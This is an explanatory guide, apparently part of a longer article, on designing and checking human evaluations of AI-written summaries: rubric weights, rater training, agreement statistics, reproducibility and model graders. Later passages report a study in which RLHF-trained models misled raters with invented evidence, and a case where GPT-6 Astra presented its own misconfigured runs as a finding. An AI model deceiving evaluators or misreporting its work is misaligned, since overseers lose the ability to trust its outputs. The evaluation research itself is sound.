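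The fit needs many pairs in which one summary is more complete and the other more accurate. If the better systems do better on both criteria, you can't tell from the fit which one people cared about. The weights will also reflect any mistakes the borrowers made. Someone who hasn't read the notice can't know that the roof is made up, so borrowers' choices would probably give accuracy too little weight.

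The harm errors cause is a better guide when it is easy to estimate. Suppose 40 borrowers have reserved books, and each would waste half an hour if the summary left out Hill Street, for a total of 20 hours. Leaving out the reading hour would waste half an hour for each of 12 families, or 6 hours. If there is a 20% chance that the reopening date slips, and 60 people would then make a wasted half-hour trip, presenting the date as definite wastes an expected 6 hours. The word "roof" and the missing £240,000 waste none of the borrowers' time. On these invented figures, A's errors waste 6 hours and B's waste 26, so A is better unless the date is almost certain to slip. The estimates are rough, but people can argue about them with evidence, which is hard to do with a weight of 70%.

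Experts can also set the weights directly. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of financial and legal reasoning, experts gave each criterion a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, using written descriptions of the levels. A second expert then marked whether they agreed with each criterion. In CoVal, the project with criteria from the public, the weights came from participants' average ratings.

Yang and colleagues instead ask which of two criteria matters more, and repeat the question for every pair. They use a language model for this, and ask about each pair in both orders so that the order doesn't decide the result. The more important criterion gets a fixed ratio over the other, such as 2. Suppose accuracy matters more than completeness, and both matter more than format. The ratios form a table:

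| | Accuracy | Completeness | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Completeness | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Format | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, a set of numbers that fits all the ratios as closely as possible. With three criteria, a shortcut is to multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root and scale the results to add up to 1. This gives 0.49 for accuracy, 0.31 for completeness and 0.20 for format. If the answers contradict one another, for example because format also ranks above accuracy, the model compares the criteria again.

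On six sets of paired answers, using these weights instead of equal weights improved accuracy in picking the better answer by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. When the model assigned numerical weights directly, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.8. Yang and colleagues chose some of their method's settings separately for each set, which may have made the improvement look larger than it would be on new data.

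*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from changing the weights while keeping the criteria and judgements the same. One scheme it tested, which gives less weight to overlapping criteria, had improved accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 points in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Both studies used model graders, so the results may differ with human raters. Still, the effects are small enough that a team with limited time should probably improve its criteria before adjusting the weights.

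### Asking for an overall judgement

A separate question such as "Overall, how well would this summary serve a borrower?" can reveal problems that the criteria miss. For example, true statements can mislead when combined, as in the example about the repairs and the reading hour under accuracy. A rater may also dislike A because the due date is buried in a paragraph, even if the rubric doesn't ask how easy it is to find. CoVal's criteria, too, only partly predicted which answers people preferred.

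The question is most useful when its answer conflicts with the combined score. The library could collect the summaries where the two differ most and ask raters to explain the difference. If several raters mention the buried due date, the rubric needs a new criterion. If they mention only faults the rubric already covers, the weights may be wrong.

Whether raters give their overall preference before or after judging specific qualities may affect their answers. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters gave their overall preference for each of 23 pairs of answers first, and the paper acknowledges that this may have influenced their later judgements. A rater who has just preferred answer A may look for reasons to score it well. If the overall question comes last, raters may just add up their scores on the criteria, in which case their answer will add little information. The library could give each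 order to half its raters, or have different people answer the overall question.

The weighted average should also exclude the overall score. The overall score already reflects completeness and accuracy, so including it would count both twice. It would also hide conflicts between the overall score and the average, which make the overall score worth collecting.

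## Training raters and testing whether they agree

Even a careful rubric produces poor scores if raters can't apply it, or if each applies it differently. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of machine summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts who had written about summarisation research rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, accuracy, fluency and relevance. Both groups had the same instructions, but the correlation between their average scores for each summary was close to zero.

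One summary described a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, and said the fall was caught on "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5 for accuracy and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 for accuracy, even though its facts were right, and 2.8 for fluency. The workers' scores tended to be similar on all four criteria, which suggests that they were rating a general impression.

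The usual screening had not prevented this. Each crowd worker had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more. Comparing agreement within each group would not have exposed the problem either. At first, the experts agreed with each other slightly less than the crowd workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 after they rechecked scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. They could see each other's scores while rechecking, so the 0.71 partly reflects their willingness to compromise.

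### Choosing raters

Krishna and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested candidates on story summaries with planted errors. Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "Master" qualification gave the right yes-or-no answer 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time.

Crowd workers can do better when the task relies on knowledge they already have. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers proficient in German judged TikTok content for hate speech, and an expert judged 120 of the same items without seeing their answers. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, averaged 0.65 between the expert and individual crowd workers and 0.47 between the crowd workers themselves. But in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers agreed with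 the study's human coders less than the coders agreed with each other.

The safest way to choose raters is to test them on the task. For UniSumEval, Lee and colleagues gave candidates ten questions modeled on the real task and accepted only those who got all ten right. They paid raters 50% above the average American minimum wage, with a $25 bonus for 500 good annotations in a row. Rating 2,025 summaries cost more than $30,000, or about $15 per summary.

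The library can use non-experts to check a closure notice, as long as they read it closely. Borrowers are good judges of whether a summary is useful to them. Summaries of medical records need raters who would recognise a wrong dose.

### Instructions and a pilot

Zhang, Gao and colleagues write in *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) that new raters benefit from detailed instructions and scored examples with an explanation of each score. They criticise a scale for short stories on which a 2 for complexity means "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements" and a 4 means "mostly complex with minor areas lacking depth". They had a language model write a fuller version, which, for example, describes the few elements in a story that scores 2 as underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected. Such rewrites made language models agree more with people and with one another. The researchers did not test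 them on human raters, who would still have to decide what counts as underdeveloped.

Borderline examples help most with decisions like that. For the library's question, "Does it tell readers that the reopening date may change?", the instructions should state whether "aims to reopen on 14 April" passes, and why. The library might pass it because readers know that people sometimes miss their aims. Raters don't need an example to see that "will definitely reopen on 14 April" fails.

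A pilot then shows which borderline cases the instructions have missed. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, describe how they trained three people to record details of research papers, such as whether each paper reported how many raters it used. Training took three weeks:

1. The team met to go through the instructions.
2. Everyone worked through the same ten papers alone.
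3. The lead researchers compared each person's answers with their own, discussed the differences one to one, and rewrote definitions that had turned out to be ambiguous.
4. Everyone worked through five new papers alone.

In the last round, the trainees agreed with the leads on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, 69% of the single-answer multiple-choice questions and 53% of the multiple-answer ones. One of the leads later checked 105 of the papers that other people had annotated.

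If raters discuss a summary before writing down their answers, the most confident person may decide for everyone. The second round has to use new summaries, because people who have just discussed a summary will agree about it whether or not the rules have improved. The library could follow the same steps with 30 summaries of old notices, including some bad summaries. If it changes a rule afterwards, raters have to rescore any summaries it wants to keep in the results.

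Mei and colleagues reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long machine-written answers. Only 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the ratings, such as training or a pilot, and only about half included the raters' instructions.

### Checking raters as they work

Raters who pass a test in the first week may be skimming by the fourth. To catch this, the library can mix in summaries with known answers, such as an otherwise correct summary with the reopening date changed from 14 April to 21 April. These items should have answers that nobody could reasonably dispute, or the library will dismiss careful raters for disagreeing about a hard case. It should also replace them regularly, before raters learn to recognise them.

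Online raters may now give the work to a chatbot. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* guarded against this by disabling copying and pasting and running several checks for bots.

Drift in a rater's standards is harder to spot because the rater may still be working carefully. The simplest check is to repeat some summaries after a few weeks, mixed in with new ones so that raters don't notice the repeats. Suppose a rater judges 20 old summaries again and changes six verdicts. If three change from fail to pass and three from pass to fail, the rater is inconsistent but has not become more lenient. If all six change from fail to pass, the standard has probably moved, because six random changes would all go in the same direction only one time in 32.

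Repeated ratings can also reveal problems that replacing the raters would not solve. In *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), researchers repeated an earlier study of fluency. They also asked the same people again at different times, recruited a broader range of people and changed the definition of fluency. They concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its task may have been ambiguous.

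### How many raters for each summary

A pilot can show how many people's scores to average. If ρ₁ is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same items, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

With ρ₁ = 0.39, the reliability is 0.56 for two raters, 0.76 for five and 0.84 for eight. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, took the figure of 0.39 from an existing collection of drawings rated for creativity and used it to plan its own ratings. It aimed for a reliability of at least 0.75 and ran a pilot on 30 drawings. The pilot's best estimate of ρ₁ implied about seven raters per drawing for creativity, but an estimate from 30 drawings has a wide margin of error, so *PainterBench* planned for the lowest plausible value and used twelve.

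The formula covers only random error, so it gives no warning if all the raters misread the rubric in the same way.

With a fixed budget, more raters per summary means fewer summaries. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared simulated studies that rated each document once with studies that rated half as many documents twice. System rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found nearly the opposite in simulations based on seven datasets. For the same total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could make comparisons of two models more reproducible.

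The two studies probably differ because they had different goals. The first needed only a stable ranking of systems, so rating a wider range of documents was more useful than rating each one twice. The second used methods that account for variation between raters, and estimating that variation takes many ratings of each item. To choose between two models, the library could have one person rate most summaries and everyone rate a small shared set, as OpenAI did in 2020. To find out how borrowers differ in what they want, it should ask many borrowers about a few summaries.

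People seem to choose the number of raters by habit. Three was the most common number in the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, and none of those papers used a statistical power calculation to decide how many items to rate.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two raters each pass or fail the same 100 summaries for accuracy:

| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater passes** | 80 | 8 |
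| **First rater fails** | 7 | 5 |

They give the same verdict on 85 summaries, so their raw agreement is 0.85. But much of this could be due to chance, as with the physicians' agreement on HealthBench. The first rater passes 88% of summaries and the second 87%. If they passed summaries at random at those rates, the probability that both would pass a given summary is 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766, and the probability that both would fail it is 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.78.

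Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} = 0.31$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance (the result uses the unrounded 0.7812). A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

The low kappa reflects a real problem. The raters agreed on only five of the 20 summaries that at least one of them failed. Their agreement on the other 80 is little reassurance if the library wants raters to find inaccurate summaries.

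### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have judged the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some items. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement, 0.15 in the example. D_e is the disagreement expected between two verdicts drawn at random from both raters' combined verdicts. Those comprise 175 passes and 25 fails, so D_e is about 0.22. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.22, or 0.32, almost the same as kappa.

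Alpha can also account for how far apart two scores are. The version normally used for numerical scales squares the difference between them, so scores of 2 and 5 count as nine times the disagreement between 2 and 3. This makes sense on a seven-point scale, because two raters who give a summary 5 and 6 have understood it in much the same way, whereas two who give it 1 and 6 probably haven't.

### Agreement on different criteria

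A single figure for a whole rubric can hide large differences between criteria. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, give separate figures for each criterion in a set of 631 short essays by German students. In one task, called Nudging, students had to give arguments for and against using personalised prompts to get people to save energy. Two or three student assistants from the economics department rated each essay, after training that included a trial round and a discussion of the results. Their agreement, on Krippendorff's alpha, was:

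| What raters had to decide | Answers | Nudging task | Other economics tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the student take the task seriously and stay on the subject? | Yes or no | 0.68 | 0.15 to 0.84 |
| Does the essay refer to the problem in the task? | Yes or no | 0.65 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Is the argument coherent, consistent and free of contradictions? | 0 to 3 | 0.30 | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| Does it contain coherent economic argumentation? | Yes or no | 0.17 | 0.36 |
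| Does it reach a clear conclusion? | Yes or no | 0.04 | 0.32 to 0.54 |

A yes-or-no question doesn't guarantee agreement. Raters agreed less on the yes-or-no question about economic argumentation than on the four-point coherence scale, although the scale gave them more ways to differ. To answer the argumentation question, raters must know some economics and decide how good an argument has to be to get a yes. Baumartz and colleagues suggest that raters may have set different standards.

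Raters agreed somewhat more on questions about specific facts. In the medical tasks, most criteria asked whether an essay named a particular diagnosis, test, symptom or treatment. Agreement was at least "tentatively acceptable" on 32 of the 72 medical criteria, including the total scores, but on only five of the 31 in economics.

The results for the other economics tasks show that agreement depends on more than a question's wording. Raters agreed fairly well about whether students had taken the Nudging task seriously, but alpha for the same question was only 0.15 in a task about pilots' pay. The raters were unanimous on 93% of the essays about pilots' pay, but almost every student had taken that task seriously, so a few disputed essays were enough to bring alpha close to zero, as in the example with 100 summaries.

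The total scores were more consistent than the scores on most of the separate criteria, with an alpha of 0.57 to 0.75 across the eight tasks. As with content units, raters can give similar totals while disagreeing about the parts. The total might therefore be good enough for ranking students, but the scores on separate criteria would be a poor basis for telling a student what to improve.

### Why the usual cut-offs are arbitrary

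Researchers often call an alpha above 0.8 good and one from about 0.67 to 0.8 tentatively acceptable. Baumartz and colleagues use these labels but also cite research that criticises fixed thresholds.

Kappa and alpha depend on how common each answer is. If the two raters in the earlier example had both passed 45 summaries and both failed 40, with the same 15 disagreements, kappa would be 0.70 instead of 0.31. A cut-off between those values would accept the raters in one case and reject them in the other, although they disagreed equally often.

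Whether raters appear to agree also depends on the measure used. For coherence in the Nudging task, alpha was 0.30, which the researchers describe as unreliable, but the intraclass correlation, another common measure, was 0.85, which they count as good. The version of the intraclass correlation they used is more lenient than alpha because it estimates the reliability of the raters' average and ignores constant differences in how strict raters are.

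How much agreement is enough depends on how the scores will be used. A modest alpha may be enough for comparing two systems over 500 summaries, because random disagreements largely cancel out, but not for deciding whether one summary of a patient's record is safe to use. The library could report the full table of verdicts for each criterion instead of relying on a label, and check whether its conclusion changes when it leaves out each rater in turn.

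### Finding the cause of low agreement

Low agreement has several possible causes, which need different remedies:

| Cause | Typical signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | Raters explain the criterion in different ways | Rewrite it, add borderline examples and rescore |
| Careless rater | One person misses known errors and changes answers at random | Retrain or replace the rater and discard the bad scores |
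| Missing knowledge | Mistakes cluster on technical items | Provide background material or hire someone who has the knowledge |
| Difference of taste | Raters understand the rule in the same way and still disagree after discussion | Report the split, or decide whose preference counts |

Telling these apart requires knowing why raters chose their answers. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people labelled sentences that expressed an evaluation, and agreement was low. The guidelines had not specified whether to include evaluations that a sentence only implies. But the raters had labelled whole sentences, so the researchers couldn't tell which words had prompted each label. They recommend having raters mark those words. All the raters were non-native speakers of English, so missing knowledge may also have contributed to the low agreement.

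A rater who disagrees with the others may still be careful. Baumartz and colleagues traced the near-zero agreement about conclusions in the Nudging task largely to rater B. On economic argumentation, B differed from rater A but not from rater C. B seems more likely to have understood particular criteria differently than to have been generally inattentive, and a conversation with B might have fixed the problem.

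It also helps to check whether a second group of raters disagrees on the same items. If it does, the items or the rules are a more likely cause than the raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, two crowd workers were 10 percentage points more likely to give different answers on texts that had divided the original coders than on texts where the coders had been unanimous. Similarly, in the hate-speech study, pairs of raters agreed on 56% to 69% of items about contested topics and on more than 90% of items about clear-cut ones.

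### Averaging disagreement or reporting it

Some disagreement will remain after a team has corrected unclear rules and careless ratings. One reason to combine the ratings into one answer is that many of the remaining differences are accidental mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Another reason is that a team choosing a model needs a single result.

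Voting lowers accuracy when raters are wrong more often than right. If each of three raters is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the rubric is misleading, the majority is right 35% of the time. In *SummEval*, averaging five crowd workers' scores did not make them agree with the experts' scores.

A stronger reason for reporting disagreement is that an average can describe an opinion nobody holds. Suppose five borrowers rate a summary 5 for usefulness because it is short, and five parents rate it 1 because it leaves out the reading hour. The average of 3 makes the summary look mediocre, when half the raters found it very useful and the other half found it useless. If the parents were outnumbered, a majority vote could hide their objection.

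When raters disagree about accuracy, they should usually settle it by going back to the source, where they can check whether the notice mentions a roof. For usefulness or tone, the library should report how the answers were distributed and who gave them. It can do both if it keeps every rater's answers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used majority votes for one analysis and probabilities based on all the raters' votes for another.

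Only 46% of the papers in the review by Mei and colleagues reported any measure of agreement between raters, and about 30% explained how they resolved disagreements. Of the papers that explained this, 38% used a majority vote, 24% took an average and 17% had raters reach a consensus.

### Repeating published evaluations

The most demanding test is for another team to repeat the whole evaluation with new raters. The ReproHum project planned more than 50 such repeats in natural language processing research with 20 partner laboratories, according to CiTIUS's *ReproHum investigating reproducibility of human evaluations in natural language processing*.

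Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, looked for studies that could be repeated. They started with 177 papers and set aside those that were unsuitable or would cost too much to repeat. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 had published enough information. The team wrote to the researchers behind all 116 and heard back about 39%. Only 20 papers, with 28 experiments, could be checked in detail. None of the 28 experiments had formal training sessions for raters, and only one had a practice session. The team chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them.

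The project then relaxed its plan and let the laboratories agree on sensible solutions where details were missing. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 26 experiments, 18 of which had been repeated twice and eight once. For each experiment, it gives the variation in the systems' scores between the original and the repeats, as a percentage of the average score. The paper classes variation of up to about 10% as good reproducibility, up to about 30% as medium and anything higher as poor. Eight experiments were good, 13 medium and five poor, with two close to a boundary.

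When a study is repeated, the scores can change while the ranking stays the same. In one study of questions and answers for children's stories, the best machine system's average readability score fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5 when another laboratory repeated the work, but all three sets of texts kept their order. The ranking held in three of the six original experiments in the 2025 round. In a fourth, which compared two summarising systems, one laboratory got the original result and another got the reverse.

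In the other two experiments, the rankings mostly changed when the experiment was repeated. In one, raters judged how well rewritten sentences kept their meaning, and the system with the highest score in the original had the lowest in the repeat. In the other, two people checked definitions of scientific terms for errors. Both raters found an error in 16% of one system's definitions in the original and 57% in the repeat.

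These results may be better than the field's average, because the project could repeat only studies whose authors had kept adequate records. Some designs still seem more dependable than others. Of the 14 experiments known to have had seven or more raters, 13 had a variation below 23. Variation averaged 16 in experiments that asked raters to compare outputs and 23 in those that asked for direct ratings. The two worst results came from asking people to count things, such as contradicted facts, but this measure divides by the average, so small counts exaggerate it. Many of the comparison experiments also had more raters and fewer possible answers, and 26 experiments are too few to tell which of these features made the difference.

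## Checking that the scores mean what they should

A second group of raters can reproduce a study's scores by making the same mistakes as the first. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check machine-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. The workers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 by Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance, which the researchers considered good. In a follow-up with the same kinds of text, workers reported factual errors in only 4.3% of ordinary answers. The researchers checked a sample themselves and found factual errors in 20.3%.

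The instructions had told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but many probably didn't look very hard. Raters who overlook most errors will pass nearly every answer, so they will agree with each other most of the time. To find mistakes that all the raters share, a team has to compare their scores with a source outside the group.

### Planting known errors

One way is to extend the known-answer checks from the previous section and count how many planted errors the raters find. The library would start with summaries that two careful people have checked line by line against the notice, then change one detail in each, such as moving a date, naming the wrong branch, deleting "expected" or mentioning a roof that isn't in the notice. Mixing in unchanged summaries shows whether raters are finding the errors or just failing a lot of summaries.

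The library should count the results separately for each type of error, because raters who notice nearly every wrong date may still miss most of the deleted qualifications. It can also use the results to correct its figures for real summaries. Suppose raters catch a share s of the planted errors and wrongly fail a share f of the unchanged summaries. If a share t of the model's real summaries contain an error, the share p that raters fail will be

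$$p = st + f(1 - t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

If raters catch 30 of 40 planted errors and wrongly fail 2 of 40 unchanged summaries, s is 0.75 and f is 0.05. If they fail 22% of the real summaries, the estimated share with errors is (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.75 − 0.05), or about 24%. If they had caught only 15 of the 40 planted errors, the estimate would be about 52%.

These estimates are rough, because catching 30 out of 40 planted errors is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The formula also assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as the model's own, so the library should plant the kinds of error its model makes.

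Errors that are too obvious test only whether raters are paying attention. Hosking and colleagues checked for attention by sometimes pairing an answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. Workers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, but an answer about the wrong subject is much easier to notice than a wrong date.

The workers also marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors and contradictions, although being off topic doesn't make an answer false or self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer and let it influence their judgement of each kind of error.

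### Changing only the style

The experiment suggested under format, which changes a summary's layout but not its claims, also works for tone and length. Different raters should judge each version, since a rater who sees both will notice that they make the same claims.

It is hard to change a summary's tone without changing its meaning. If a more confident version of Summary B says that the library "will reopen on 14 April", raters should give it a lower accuracy score, because it drops "expected", which was part of the claim. The library could instead use two copies of the same summary, with "Here is an expert summary of the notice" above one and "I don't know much about libraries, but here is a summary" above the other.

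In their follow-up, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone by giving the models hidden instructions. One told them to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told them to sound cautious and uncertain. After leaving out refusals, the results for factual errors were:

| Style of answer | Share that workers marked as wrong | Share that researchers marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|
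| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers reported the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error workers reported was real, they caught at most 57% of the wrong answers in the cautious style and 9% in the confident style. Asking the models for simple or complex language barely changed how many factual errors workers reported.

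The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' figures come from 300 answers in five styles, or about 60 per style. That's too few to show that confident answers had more errors than cautious ones, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance.

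Overall ratings don't solve the problem. In the first experiment, a separate group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the follow-up, answers that people found more assertive also got higher overall scores (correlation 0.68). Workers who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with those errors than the separate group's did, which is a good reason to have different people give the overall rating.

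If the library finds that tone affects its accuracy scores, it can give raters a list of separate claims instead of the summary, so they can check each claim without reading the confident opening. Coverage ratings need the same kind of test, because they rose with length in the study described under completeness.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Raters may also judge an answer by what they have heard about its writer. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six GPT and Claude models to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page correctly described the assigned model for a third of the participants, but described a better model for another third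 and a worse one for the rest.

Before starting the tasks, people who had read about a better model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who had read about a worse one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The description had no clear effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used.

The researchers then looked at what correlated with a change of opinion. The change in a person's rating of the model's usefulness and ease of use had a correlation of −0.01 with the quality of their work and 0.47 with whether the model had met their expectations. For the change in their rating of its intelligence, the correlations were 0.11 with work quality and 0.50 with met expectations.

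The study shows convincingly that a description can affect ratings, but it's less clear that quality has no effect. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters. With such a noisy measure, even a real link between quality and opinion would look weak. Participants were also giving their opinion of a model in general, and it's reasonable to be disappointed by a model that is worse than advertised.

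Morabito and colleagues conclude that votes on sites such as Chatbot Arena partly measure how well companies manage expectations. But Chatbot Arena doesn't name the two models before the vote, so the conclusion fits much better with ratings from people who know which model they're using. Hiding names works only if raters can't recognise a model by its style, and some graders in OpenAI's GDPval test might have recognised models this way.

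The library should remove names from its files, shuffle the summaries and use the same font for all of them. Afterwards, it can ask raters to guess which of two models wrote each summary. If they are right about half the time, they probably couldn't tell the models apart. To measure the effect of a name directly, it could tell half the raters that a librarian wrote a summary and the other half that a chatbot wrote it.

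### Comparing scores with an outcome

A summary is supposed to inform people who haven't read the source, so the library can test whether it does. It would give borrowers a summary without the notice, ask them questions about the closure and let them answer "the summary doesn't say". Careful readers of the two summaries would probably do as follows:

| Question | Correct answer | Readers of A | Readers of B |
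|---|---|---|---|
| When are books that fall due during the closure due back? | 21 April | Right | Right |
| Where can I collect a reserved book? | Hill Street | Right | Doesn't say |
| Is the reading hour cancelled? | Yes | Right | Doesn't say |
| Could the library reopen later than 14 April? | Yes | Wrong | Right |

A gives readers three right answers and one wrong one, while B gives them two right answers and leaves two questions unanswered. The library should count wrong and missing answers separately, because readers who know they are missing an answer can ring the library to ask.

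Some people will guess correctly without any summary, and others will make mistakes even with the full notice. Two more groups of readers can measure this, one with no text and one with the notice. If a is the share of correct answers in each group, the summary's value is

$$\frac{a_{\text{summary}} - a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{notice}} - a_{\text{none}}}$$

If readers answer 30% of the questions correctly without any text, 90% with the notice and 75% with the summary, the summary gives them three quarters of the benefit of reading the notice. The library can then check whether summaries with higher completeness scores also help readers more. If they don't, the rubric probably includes facts that borrowers don't need. Someone still has to choose the questions, preferably after asking borrowers what they want to know and before seeing any summaries.

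For professional work, a natural outcome to check scores against is whether an employer would accept the work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised everything those two models produced if a person had submitted it.

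Work can receive a fair score and still be unusable. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. By contrast, Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates its chart-making.

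### When approval rises but accuracy doesn't

Outcome checks are especially useful after a model has had more training, because people may like its answers better without the answers being more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using questions with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

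Raters judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They never saw the same question twice, and they earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how training changed the share of answers they approved, and how often they approved wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
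|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model based on ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. After training, the model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Some of its faulty programs passed all three to five tests a rater had written. The raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they weren't being lazy.

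Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since criticized the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. This made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer, by a language model's estimate. The reward model was given no passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters also work with limited information.

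Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the first row of the table with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or the training for the other two rows.

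The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It is still informative about raters, because people with the same time and passages approved far more wrong answers when the arguments were better. A library that changes its model should remeasure its raters' catch rate on errors like the new model's, because raters who could spot the old model's clumsy mistakes may miss more polished ones.

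### Testing a model grader against people

Model graders now apply many rubrics that people wrote, and their scores need all of these checks as well as a comparison with human ratings. For that comparison, several people and the grader should score the same summaries with the same rubric, using only summaries that weren't used to write the grader's instructions.

Zhang and colleagues followed this rule when they rewrote the vague scale for short stories described in the previous section. They had a model rate each story several times and explain its reasoning, and kept only the explanations that ended in the score a person had given. Another model turned these into fuller instructions, which the researchers tested on ratings they had held back, to see whether the instructions would work on new stories.

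The comparison should cover each criterion and each source of answers separately. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, the GPT-5 grader's scores correlated at 0.48 with human raters' scores on work that people had produced with Claude models, but at only 0.18 on work produced with GPT models, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The check should also cover the judgement the grader will actually make. In *FinTrace*, a test of financial AI agents (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model picked the best of three attempts at each task. Four finance experts did the same for 100 tasks, and Cohen's kappa between their choices and the model's was 0.89. This strongly supports using a model to pick the best attempt, but a grader could do that well and still give unreliable scores on separate criteria.

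It is useful to compare a grader's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other. Humour and persuasiveness are hard to judge, and the GPT-5 grader's overall correlation with human raters was only 0.30. The raters' correlation with each other was also 0.30, so replacing the grader with a person would probably not have helped much.

However, a grader can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two raters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. They agree with each other on 68% of answers, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A perfect grader would agree with each of them 80% of the time. OpenAI's 2020 reward model likewise agreed with a rater slightly more often than two raters agreed with each other.

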